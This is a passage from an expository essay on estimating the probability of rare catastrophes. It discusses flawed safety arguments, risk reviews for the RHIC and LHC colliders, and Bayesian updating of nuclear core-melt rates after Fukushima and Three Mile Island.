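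A low bar lets a person make almost any warning seem urgent by claiming a large enough disaster. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after an imagined unarmed mugger who promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over the money. Price agrees that the objection is reasonable, but replies that people should rely on experts to sort serious warnings from silly ones, and that the probabilities claimed for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

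His reply depends on those probabilities being credible, and the Challenger case provides no evidence that they are. People remember Boisjoly's warning because it was correct. Estimating how often such warnings come true would require counting the false alarms as well, including engineers' objections before flights that landed safely.

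## When the argument for a low probability may be wrong

Suppose the owner of the mayor's machine commissions a safety report, and the engineers calculate a one in a billion chance that the machine will destroy the city. A number that low has to come from an argument about how the machine works, and if that argument contains a mistake, the mayor may learn very little from the number.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how much this possibility matters. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The engineers have calculated the probability of X given A, but the mayor needs the probability of X itself:

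**P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)**

In their example, a report gives a probability of one in a billion, and its argument looks very solid, so they put the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000. They think a catastrophe would be very unlikely even if the argument were flawed, and put that chance at 1 in 1,000 too. Multiplying the two gives one in a million. The possibility that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway adds only about one in a billion, so the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

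The table keeps both error figures at 1 in 1,000 and changes only the reported probability.

| Reported probability | Probability after allowing for error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in a million |
| Impossible | 1 in a million |

Once the reported figure is far below one in a million, lowering it further makes no difference. To reassure the mayor further, the engineers must make a flaw less likely or show that it would do little harm. The correction also matters only when the stakes are very high. Ord and colleagues point out that an extra one in a million chance deserves attention if it is a chance of a billion deaths, but not if it is a chance of a house fire.

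### Theory, model and calculation

An argument about risk usually applies a general theory through a model of the particular case, and then calculates a result from the model. Ord and colleagues count the argument as sound only if the theory and the model are accurate enough for the question and the calculation is correct:

**P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)**

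Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was flawed. He used the Earth's temperature and the way it conducts heat to calculate an age of 20 to 40 million years, less than a hundredth of the true age. Physicists did not yet know about radioactive decay, which supplies extra heat inside the Earth.

The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb, had an adequate theory but a poor model. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, and the test on 1 March 1954 produced 15. Their model left out the reactions of lithium-7, one of the bomb's ingredients, and those reactions supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and killed one of the boat's crew. The designers were experts in a hard science and knew that the stakes were high, so their mistake is more relevant to safety reports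 than an error in an ordinary paper would be.

Calculations can fail for much simpler reasons. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because control software from Lockheed Martin produced figures in imperial units and NASA's software treated them as metric. Errors can also stay hidden until conditions become extreme. A search routine in the standard libraries of the Java programming language was in use for nine years before someone found a bug that appears only with very long lists.

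A second team that repeated the arithmetic would probably have caught the unit error, but it would have confirmed Kelvin's answer. Cautious assumptions would not have helped him either, because he could have widened the range of every measurement and still not accounted for the missing heat. Ord and colleagues therefore recommend checking a result with independent theories and models as well as independent calculations.

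### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues estimate the probability that an argument is flawed from a reference class of published research. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large biomedical database. Under one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat a field's retraction rate as a lower bound on its rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are not retracted.

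Small errors are much more common. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the times they give a drug. People who assess risks have more time to check their work, so Ord and colleagues suggest a rate of about 1 mistake in 1,000 simple calculations.

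A safety report for a major experiment may be more reliable than these cases suggest. Physics may be less prone to error than medicine, more experts read the report before anyone acts on it, and some retractions result from misconduct, which the formula was not meant to cover. But a long argument has more places to go wrong, and people who expect a certain answer tend to find it. Even extensive review can miss errors. In 2007 a magnet for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, burst during a test because of a design error. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, reports that four engineering reviews had missed the error. The director of the laboratory that built the magnet said they were "dumbfounded that we missed some very simple balance of forces".

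"Flawed" also has to mean the same thing in both parts of the formula. If it includes every rounding error, flawed arguments are common, but a flaw hardly raises the probability of a catastrophe. If it includes only errors that undermine the conclusion, flaws are rarer but each raises that probability more. Combining the frequency of small errors with the danger of large ones will overstate the risk.

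The closest reference class for a collider safety report is other collider safety reports. There are only a few, but critics have examined them closely.

### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. After press reports that it might destroy the Earth, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to assess the danger, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts. They considered three ways a collision might cause a catastrophe. It might create a black hole. It might shift empty space into a state of lower energy, and this "vacuum decay" would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Or it might produce a *strangelet*, a hypothetical clump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks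 of ordinary nuclei. A strangelet with a negative charge could attract and absorb nuclei, growing until it had consumed the planet.

In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues relied mainly on theory. A strangelet disaster would require strange matter to be stable in bulk, small pieces of it to last long enough, their most stable form to be negatively charged, and a collision to produce such a piece. Physicists considered each of these conditions unlikely.

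The physicists also argued by analogy with cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with matter for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe that could have affected us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first puts the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay below 2 in 10³⁶.

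The Moon's survival under cosmic rays is weaker evidence that colliders won't produce dangerous strangelets than it first appears, because the collisions differ. A cosmic ray usually hits a nucleus that is almost at rest, so whatever it produces keeps moving at close to the speed of light. A strangelet moving that fast would probably break up before it could stop. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out slowly enough to survive.

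Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, looked for a closer natural match to collider collisions. Cosmic rays occasionally collide head-on in space, and any slow strangelets they made would drift into the gas that forms new stars. Stars that contained one would eventually explode, but astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. Dar and colleagues concluded from this that RHIC had less than a 1 in 500 million chance per year of producing a dangerous strangelet.

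They added that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that this was a mistake. Their bound allowed a yearly risk of 1 in 500 million, which adds up to about a 63% chance of disaster over that time. Over the planned ten years, the risk could be up to 1 in 50 million, which Kent multiplied by the world's population of six billion to get 120 expected deaths. He thought no government would approve an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He also stressed that these figures are upper bounds, and that the true risk may be zero.

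Kent found another mistake in the first version of the Brookhaven report, which had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". He later suggested how the mistake might have arisen. On the report's most cautious assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to make a dangerous strangelet, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 on the Moon. The Moon's chance of survival would then be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, practically zero. But if RHIC has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of making one, the expected number on the Moon falls to one, and the Moon's chance of survival rises to 37%. The Moon's existence is therefore strong evidence against a near-certain disaster but almost no evidence against a 1 in 10,000 risk. Jaffe and colleagues removed the claim and tightened the bound to 1 in 100,000.

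The supernova argument also had a gap. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes Kent's suggestion that strangelets might last longer than a millionth of a second but less than a million years. Those made in space would decay before they reached a star, while those made at RHIC could still do harm. Jaffe and colleagues accepted that such assumptions would invalidate the bound, but replied that the assumptions would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely.

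Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument of Dar and colleagues. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error. The possibility of error would then add more risk than Dar and colleagues calculated, unless the chance of a disaster given an error was below about 1 in 1.5 million per year.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) found a flaw in the argument that catastrophes must be rare because the Earth has survived. RHIC had by then been running for five years. Because of observation selection, we would find that the Earth had survived even if catastrophes were common. Other planets and old stars are better evidence about strangelets and black holes, since many of them could have been destroyed without killing us. They are not evidence about vacuum decay, because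 its effects travel at the speed of light and would kill us as soon as we could see them.

Tegmark and Bostrom therefore used the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes often sterilised whole regions of space, most observers should live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that such catastrophes strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven report suggested that natural collisions were at least 1,000 times as likely to cause a disaster as accelerators, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

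Kent found a mistake in this correction as well. He explains in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that if catastrophes destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of lasting another four billion years as one that formed early. The formation date is evidence only about catastrophes that would also have ruined the region before the planet existed. Vacuum decay would have done this, unlike a passing asteroid or strangelet, so the method may still work for vacuum decay, where it was most needed. But Kent also objected to the factor of 1,000, which falls to 10 on the most cautious assumptions in the Brookhaven report.

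### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The safety case for the LHC changed several times before the machine started in 2008. According to Johnson, physicists said in 1999 that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that the LHC might do so if space has extra dimensions. CERN, which runs the LHC, replied in 2003 that any black hole would evaporate almost at once through *Hawking radiation*. Nobody had observed this radiation, and physicists hoped to see it at the LHC, among other places. After a pioneer of the theory expressed doubts in 2004, CERN asked for a new analysis.

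In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) use several arguments so that their case does not depend on any one of them. They first argue on general grounds that these black holes would evaporate. In quantum physics, a heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conservation law prevents it, and no such law would prevent these black holes from decaying. They should last about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

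Giddings and Mangano then assume that the black holes do not evaporate and are stable. Most would start with an electric charge, and matter slows charged particles down. Cosmic rays would have made the same black holes, and the Earth or the Sun would have stopped many of them. Both have survived for billions of years, so a stable black hole from the LHC could be dangerous only if it quickly lost its charge. Losing charge depends on quantum principles like those behind evaporation, so it would be odd for a black hole to lose its charge but not evaporate.

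The longest part of their paper supposes that a stable, neutral black hole does form. How fast it would grow depends on the distance at which gravity starts to behave as it does in ordinary three-dimensional space. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the Sun has left to shine. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars called white dwarfs long ago, yet astronomers observe white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case.

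Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails. As with the comparisons to a rocket, a submarine and a reactor, extra arguments add little if a single mistake could defeat them all. The connection between the first two arguments helps, because a mistake about evaporation would probably mean that the black holes also kept their charge. But the second and third arguments share a weakness, since both assume that physicists know what cosmic rays produce and where those products stop.

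Plaga (2008), in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, questioned Giddings and Mangano's starting assumptions. He described a black hole that evaporates slowly while it absorbs matter, and gives off enough radiation to harm the laboratory or the Earth. He argued that they had left out this plausible kind of black hole, but did not claim that they had made a technical mistake. Giddings and Mangano published a critical reply, although Johnson says that it did not address all of Plaga's points.

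*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), CERN's official review by Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, concluded that the survival of stars and planets shows such collisions "cannot be dangerous". Mangano was also one of the five physicists who wrote it. Johnson notes that CERN relied largely on its own physicists, and that Ellis later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion" because he thought the cosmic-ray argument always settled the matter. He may have been right, but reviewers who are sure of the answer are less likely to notice a gap in the argument. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk and another argue that the danger is real, with each criticising the other's work. Kent made a similar proposal earlier, in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*.

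Critics have found errors or gaps in most of these collider arguments, so the chance that such an argument is flawed is far higher than 1 in 1,000. None of the flaws has turned out to hide a real danger, but nobody would have survived to record one that did, so the chance of a fatal flaw is unknown.

### Objections to the method

Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't rule out everyday acts like dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that such acts won't destroy the world. They say that no plausible mechanism connects the pencil to a disaster, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause one, so the two tiny risks cancel out. This works well for pencils, but someone still has to decide which mechanisms are plausible enough to count. A collider's possible benefits may also partly offset its risks, since Kent allows that its discoveries might one day save many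 lives.

Doubt about an argument can lower a moderate probability as easily as raise it, and a reported probability of 99% should usually fall. But when a report gives a probability of one in a billion, doubt raises the estimate, because almost any figure someone would choose without the report is higher. This reasoning is weaker when the report gives an upper bound, as Dar and colleagues did, because the true risk may already be far below it.

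Ord and colleagues could also be mistaken, so they apply the method to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the mayor should accept the reported figure, the estimate becomes 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. That is still a hundred times the reported figure. Critics make mistakes too. In 2015 Kent corrected his own paper, in which he had accidentally doubled one of the Brookhaven bounds.

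The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit this and work backwards from an acceptable level of risk. Suppose people would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and only 1 in 10,000 safety arguments of similar quality has a serious flaw. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument, and conclude that CERN's review should not be the final assessment of the risk.

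Many physicists would find 0.15% far too high. Even if the cosmic-ray argument had a gap, most of the theoretical reasons to doubt strangelets would remain. But some of those reasons are part of the safety argument itself, and a flaw in the underlying theory could invalidate several at once.

A probability estimate doesn't help here unless reasons support it. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos studied whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found convincing reasons that it could not. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly said later that the calculated chance had been slightly under three in a million. Kent could find no basis for this figure in the original analysis, and the physicist Hans Bethe thought Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

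The mayor still needs to estimate how likely a disaster would be if the engineers withdrew their report. If the mayor's estimate is 1 in 1,000, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the report raises the probability of disaster from the reported one in a billion to about one in a million. If the estimate is one in a million, the same chance of a flaw raises it only to about two in a billion.

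## How far one accident should move the estimate

Suppose another city switches on a machine like the mayor's, and it destroys that city. The mayor's own machine is still off, and the mayor has to decide how much to raise the estimated risk of switching it on. Depending on what the mayor assumed beforehand, the estimate might reasonably rise by a tenth, double, or go up eightyfold.

### Updating a rate

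Statisticians often express a prior for a rate as an imaginary record of *a* events in *b* years, which gives a starting estimate of a/b. Real experience is then added to the imaginary record. After one event in *T* further years, the estimate becomes

**(a + 1) / (b + T)**

If the mayor's prior is one disaster in 100 machine-years, and machines elsewhere then run for 300 machine-years without trouble, the estimate falls to 1 in 400. If one of them then destroys a city, the estimate rises to 2 in 400, or 1 in 200. A longer clean record would have lowered both figures, but the accident would still have doubled the estimate.

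The size of the jump depends on *a*, which is the firmness *v* in Davidson's formula for events that have never happened. The first event doubles the estimate if *a* is 1 and triples it if *a* is 0.5, as in the Jeffreys prior. A nuclear attack next year would raise Laplace's estimate of the yearly risk from 1.2% to 2.4%, and Jeffreys' from 0.6% to 1.8%. Later events matter less because each adds one to a larger total. If *a* is 1, the tenth event takes the total from 10 to 11 and raises the estimate by a tenth.

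The rule is exact if events occur independently at a constant rate and the prior is a gamma distribution. Most disagreements over real accidents are about whether these assumptions hold.

### Core melts, calculated and observed

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused three reactor cores to melt at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, calculated how much this should raise the estimated rate of core melts. They began by comparing a 2008 American industry study, which estimated about one core melt per 50,000 reactor-years, with the worldwide record of ten core-melt accidents in about 14,500 reactor-years, or one per 1,450.

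Bad luck is unlikely to explain a gap that large. If the true rate had been 1 in 50,000 throughout, the chance of ten or more accidents would have been less than one in a trillion. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance would have been about three in a million.

But the two figures describe different reactors. The industry study covered American plants in recent years, while the record goes back to the 1950s and includes every country. Half of the ten accidents happened by 1969, when few reactors existed, and some involved experimental designs. Only Three Mile Island, Greifswald in East Germany and Fukushima are listed as pressurised or boiling water reactors.

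The calculated figures also left things out. Lévêque (2013) explains in *The risk of a major nuclear accident* that at Fukushima the earthquake knocked out the regional power grid and the tsunami flooded the plant's backup generators. The plant had no outside electricity for 11 days, whereas safety assessments generally assumed that power would return within 24 hours. Some of the inputs were wrong too. A Japanese research institute had put the annual chance of an earthquake above magnitude 8 at less than 2 in 100,000. Historical research has found six on that coast since the year 869, or about one every 190 years. That is more than 200 times the institute's rate.

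Wortman, Kee and Kannan (2021), in *Is Core Damage Frequency and Informative Risk Metric?*, argue that the usual calculation of core damage frequency gives too low a figure. Analysts multiply the rate of dangerous faults by the share of time when the reactor's protections are out of order. This is correct only if such faults are no more common when the protections are down. Suppose a plant has one dangerous fault every ten years and its protections are down 1% of the time. The usual calculation gives one core melt in 1,000 years. If bad maintenance makes faults five times as common while the protections are down, the answer is about one in 210 years. Wortman and colleagues conclude that regulators should not use the calculated figure at all. Lévêque views risk assessments more favourably because their main purpose is to find a plant's weakest points, which they can do even if the total is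 wrong.

### Four models of the Fukushima accident

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque compared four ways of estimating the rate before and after the accident. The table converts their results into core melts per reactor-year. The Bayesian row uses the second of the two priors described below.

| Model | Estimate for 2010 | Estimate for 2011 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1 in 1,620 | 1 in 1,500 | 1.08 |
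| Bayesian updating | 1 in 2,460 | 1 in 2,280 | 1.08 |
| Falling trend | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 3.3 |
| Recent years weigh most | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 | 44 |

**The constant-rate model** divides the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years, which assumes that reactors have been equally safe since the 1950s. Fukushima increased the count from nine to ten, which alone would raise the rate by 11%. More than 400 reactors also operated for another year, and the added reactor-years reduce the rise to 8%.

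Bayesian updating combines the real record with a prior, an imaginary record based on risk assessments. One prior comes from the upper bound in Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study and is equivalent to one melt in 3,500 reactor-years. Another comes from a 1990 study of five American plants and is equivalent to one melt in 10,000. The accident raises the estimate by 7% with the first prior and 8% with the second. Both priors lower the estimate but hardly affect how far the accident moves it, because each adds only one imaginary melt to nine real ones.

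The trend model allows the rate to fall by a constant percentage each year. With Fukushima included, the decline is about 11% a year, so the rate halves every six years. Before the accident, the model's estimate had dropped to about 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year, which gave the world's 433 reactors about a 1 in 240 chance of a melt in the next year. An accident that late in the record makes the whole decline look less steep, so the estimate rises to 3.3 times its earlier value.

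The last model gives recent years the most weight. Each year multiplies the influence of earlier experience by about 0.81, a factor Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated from the data. By 2010, the 1989 melt at Greifswald had a weight of about 0.013, and all nine accidents up to then together counted for about a fortieth of one accident. One new accident at full weight therefore multiplies the total by about 40.

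That rough calculation agrees with the 44-fold increase in the paper's table of results, but the abstract gives a tenfold increase. A later slide presentation by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2013), *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents?*, repeats the table and describes the increase as about fiftyfold.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque prefer the last model because a statistical test rejected the assumption that all past years are equally informative. They defend the large increase by arguing that Fukushima exposed weaknesses that other plants probably share. Some plants are in dangerous places, with weak regulators and owners who have not upgraded them as knowledge of natural hazards improved. These are good reasons to raise the estimate for such plants, but a 44-fold increase is hard to accept for the whole world. With 433 reactors, a rate of 1 in 510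 means nearly one core melt a year, and there had been none between 1990 and 2010. The model also had no separate term for a long-term decline in the accident rate, so improvements in reactor safety may partly explain why it gave old accidents so little weight.

In the four models, an accident raises the estimate more if one believes that reactors have become much safer. The first two models assume little or no improvement, so they start with a high rate, and one more accident is roughly what they predict. The other two start with a low rate, so the accident is more surprising and raises their estimates a great deal.

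### Counting three cores as one accident

All four results treat Fukushima as a single accident. This makes sense if the question is how often a power station has a serious accident, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns. An insurer who pays for each ruined reactor would count three. In the constant-rate model, this would bring the total from nine to twelve and raise the rate by about 30% instead of 8%.

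The estimate also depends on what counts as an accident. If only large releases of radioactive material count, Fukushima was the second such accident after Chernobyl, and a simple count roughly doubles. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2014) used three definitions in *How Fukushima Dai-ichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, the published version of the study, and found that the assumption of independent accidents fails once less serious ones are included. In *Calculating nuclear accident probabilities from empirical frequencies*, Ha-Duong and Journé (2014) reconstructed the historical record and found that a randomly chosen five-year period had a 14% chance of containing an accident at the highest level of the international scale and a 67% chance of containing one at level 4 or above.

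In a newspaper article soon after Fukushima, two French opponents of nuclear power estimated the probability of a major accident in Europe within 30 years. They counted four reactors with large releases, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, and divided by 14,000 reactor-years. They then multiplied by Europe's 143 reactors and by 30 years, and got a probability of more than 100%. Lévêque points out that they had calculated the expected number of accidents, which can be greater than one. On the same data, the probability of at least one accident is 72%. If Fukushima counts as one accident, it falls to about 46%.

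### When one failure should move the estimate greatly

A smooth prior poorly describes the mayor's doubt about whether the safety report is sound. Suppose the mayor thinks there is a 99% chance that the report's failure rate of one in a million per trial is right, and a 1% chance that the report is badly wrong and the rate is one in a thousand. Weighting each rate by its probability gives an expected rate of about 1 in 91,000.

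The machine then fails on its first trial. This is 1,000 times as probable under the worse hypothesis, so the odds in favour of that hypothesis rise from 1:99 to about 10:1. The worse hypothesis is now about 91% likely, and the expected rate is about 1 in 1,100, or 83 times as high as before.

A clean record before the failure can change this result, because each successful trial is slight evidence for the safer hypothesis.

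| Successful trials before the failure | Expected rate just before | Expected rate just after | Multiplied by | Probability of the worse hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 1,100 | 83 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 213,000 | 1 in 1,270 | 168 | 79% |
| 5,000 | 1 in 936,000 | 1 in 15,400 | 61 | 6% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 685,000 | 1.5 | 0.05% |

A failure after a thousand successes makes the estimate jump more, because the successes have lowered the expected rate without coming close to ruling out the worse hypothesis. Ten thousand successes nearly rule it out. A failure at that point would be very surprising under either hypothesis, and the mayor should suspect that something has changed, such as a worn part.

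The smooth prior and the two-hypothesis prior both follow a general rule. If an event happens now, then

**new estimate / old estimate = 1 + variance / mean²**

The mean and variance describe the estimator's beliefs about the rate just before the event. Doubling the rate makes the event twice as probable, so the event multiplies the probability of each possible rate by a factor proportional to that rate. For the smooth prior, the fraction on the right is 1/*a*. For the mayor's two hypotheses, it is about 82, because almost all the danger comes from a possibility that the mayor thought unlikely.

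Real risk assessments often leave too little room for the possibility that they are badly wrong. Lévêque cites a 1990 assessment of two reactors at Surry in Virginia, which gave an average of one core melt in about 22,000 reactor-years. Experts were 90% confident that the true rate lay between about 1 in 147,000 and 1 in 7,700. If their beliefs followed a lognormal curve, which fits these figures well, a melt at one of the reactors should have raised the estimate by a factor of only about 2.2. Adding a 1% chance that the assessment was badly wrong and the true rate was 1 in 1,000 would raise that factor to nearly five.

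Lévêque also says that one could defend the assessments because the observed frequency lies within the range for Surry. His observed frequency is one melt in 1,300 reactor-years, counting each melted core at Fukushima separately and leaving out a research reactor. But he converts the top of the range to one melt in 769 reactor-years, and the correct figure is about one in 7,700. The observed frequency is therefore well above the range, though it comes from many different kinds of reactor.

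How much someone should learn from an accident also depends on what they already knew. According to Lévêque, Fukushima was designed for a 3.1-metre wave, and the wave that hit was more than 10 metres high. The engineer Woody Epstein used old records to estimate the chance of a strong earthquake followed by a wave of more than eight metres. He concluded that this sequence alone gave a core-melt risk of about 1 in 10,000 per year. Someone who had read those records before 2011 would already have been worried about Fukushima, so the accident should have changed their estimate much less than that of someone who had trusted the official figures.

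### Three Mile Island and the Reactor Safety Study

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then. The Reactor Safety Study's figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year gives a 2% chance of at least one melt in that time. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance would have been 33%. Someone who had thought these two rates equally likely before the accident should have given about a 6% probability to the study's figure afterward.

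A Los Alamos paper, *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, nevertheless found the accident consistent with the study, whose report number was WASH-1400. It compared the accident with the study's probability for a small release of radioactive material, not with its probability for a core melt. Consistency is also a weak test. The study's upper bound for core damage was about 3 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and at that rate the chance of a melt within 400 reactor-years was about 11%. The accident did not refute that rate, but it was still evidence for a higher one.

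Even so, the accident improved the study's reputation. Rasmussen's team had warned that small leaks in the cooling system could often lead to accidents, and that operators could stop a chain of faults or make it worse. Engineers had largely disregarded small leaks until then. GAO's *Three Mile Island* (1980), a review by the auditors of the US Congress, found that most investigators blamed a combination of equipment faults, poor design, badly trained operators and inadequate procedures. This was much closer to the study's account than to the older picture of one large pipe breaking. The accident was evidence against the study's estimate but supported its method, and Lévêque reports that it revived interest in probabilistic risk assessment.

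The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 assessment of five plants produced an average of about 1 in 11,000, nearly twice the 1975 figure. Over the next 15 years or so, the industry's calculated average for American plants fell by a factor of five as owners improved them.

### Repairs after an accident

An accident is evidence that the accident rate was higher than people thought, but it also gives them a reason to reduce that rate. Bizet and Lévêque (2016), in *The economic assessment of the risks of nuclear power accidents*, list this as one reason past accident frequencies are not reliable probabilities. Each accident changes safety standards, so the next one does not come from the same process.

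The mayor can account for these effects in two steps. The disaster in the other city raises the estimate from 1 in 400 to 1 in 200. If the manufacturer then finds the cause and removes half of the total risk, the estimate for repaired machines returns to 1 in 400. Skipping the second step would leave the estimate for a repaired machine too high, at 1 in 200, while skipping the first would make it too low, at 1 in 800.

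The mayor should also check that the repair has been made. GAO found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about many of the deficiencies behind Three Mile Island for some time but had considered most of them unimportant. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque report that evidence of very high waves near Fukushima emerged in the 1980s, after the plant was built, and that neither its operator nor the Japanese regulator acted on it. Wheatley and colleagues' data on nuclear accidents after Three Mile Island suggest that repairs can also be too narrow.

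### Reasons to update less

One accident is very little evidence. A fair die lands on six five times in a row about once in 7,776 attempts, and someone who sees this happen should not immediately decide that the die is loaded. People who trust the risk assessments can likewise argue that an accident may have been bad luck and doesn't prove the assessments wrong.

This argument is good only for someone who already has strong evidence about the rate, as most people do about dice. By the rule above, someone who is very unsure of the rate should change their estimate more after one event. Lévêque complains that some opponents of nuclear power use only the accident record, while some supporters keep their earlier beliefs whatever happens. He combines the accident record with risk assessments, which he weights as if they were 1.6 melted cores in 25,000 reactor-years. Adding the recorded 11 melted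 cores in 14,000 reactor-years gives a rate of about one per 3,100 reactor-years.

People notice accidents much more than quiet years. Lévêque describes psychological research showing that people overestimate rare and frightening risks, and that even the wording of a probability affects their judgment. Most people spontaneously judge a reactor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident to be more dangerous than one with a 0.0001 probability, though the two risks are equal.

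The timing of a calculation can also introduce a bias. If accidents happen at a steady rate, someone who always divides accidents by years just after the tenth accident will overestimate the rate by about 11% on average. Someone who always does so just after the second will get twice the true rate on average. But an estimator who starts from a sensible prior, lowers the estimate after quiet years and raises it after accidents does not need to correct for this. Even if people tend to overestimate frightening risks, a particular frightening estimate may still be right. Lévêque observes that the number of core melts was closer to the public's view of the risk than to the experts' calculations.

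Many of the reactors in the record have closed, and newer ones have better protections. A meltdown in an experimental reactor in 1959 is weak evidence about a plant that opens today, and even an accident at an old plant in 2011 may not be very relevant.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque reply that reactors last for decades, so the world's fleet changes only slightly from one year to the next. The Fukushima reactors dated from the 1970s but were still running in 2011. An owner who wants to disregard the accident therefore has to show that a particular plant is not exposed to the same causes. A plant far from the sea is safe from tsunamis, but it might still lose all its electricity another way.

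A melt at a new plant would still be strong evidence against its calculated rate. Lévêque cites a rate of about one core melt in 3.7 million reactor-years for the EPR, a recent French design. If that figure were right, the chance of a melt in the first 100 reactor-years would be about 1 in 37,000, so a mistake in the calculation would be a far more likely explanation than bad luck.

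## What a fault that was caught says about a catastrophe

Suppose the mayor's machine is now running. One night its control system pushes the power far too high, and the automatic shutdown stops it before anything breaks. One adviser concludes that the machine is more dangerous than they thought, because it makes errors like this. Another concludes that it is safer, because the shutdown works. Each is right about a different quantity:

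**catastrophe rate = F × q**

F is the rate of serious faults, and q is the chance that a fault gets past every barrier. A caught fault is evidence for a higher F and a lower q, so the estimated catastrophe rate can rise or fall.

### Weighing the two effects

As after a full accident, one real fault multiplies the estimate of F by (a + 1)/a, where *a* is the number of faults in the mayor's imaginary prior record. The prior for q can be an imaginary record as well, of *s* faults that tested the barriers. A caught fault adds one success to that record and multiplies q by s/(s + 1). Together they give

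**new rate / old rate = (a + 1)/a × s/(s + 1)**

This is the change immediately after the fault, and it assumes that learning about F tells the mayor nothing about q.

In the first case, the mayor knows little about how often the machine has faults but a lot about its shutdown system. The prior for F is half a fault in 50 machine-years, or 1 in 100 a year. Engineers have tested the shutdown system 1,000 times and it failed once, so q is 1 in 1,000 and the catastrophe rate is 1 in 100,000 a year. The caught fault triples the mayor's estimate of F and hardly changes the estimate of q, so the estimated catastrophe rate rises to about 1 in 33,000 a year.

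In the second case, other cities have recorded 100 faults in 1,000 machine-years, but the mayor's machine has a new kind of shutdown system that has never been used on a real fault. The mayor has no idea whether it works, so he or she starts with q at one half and gives that guess the weight of one imaginary fault. The catastrophe rate is then 1 in 20 a year. The caught fault raises F by 1% and lowers q from one half to one quarter, so the rate falls to about 1 in 40 a year.

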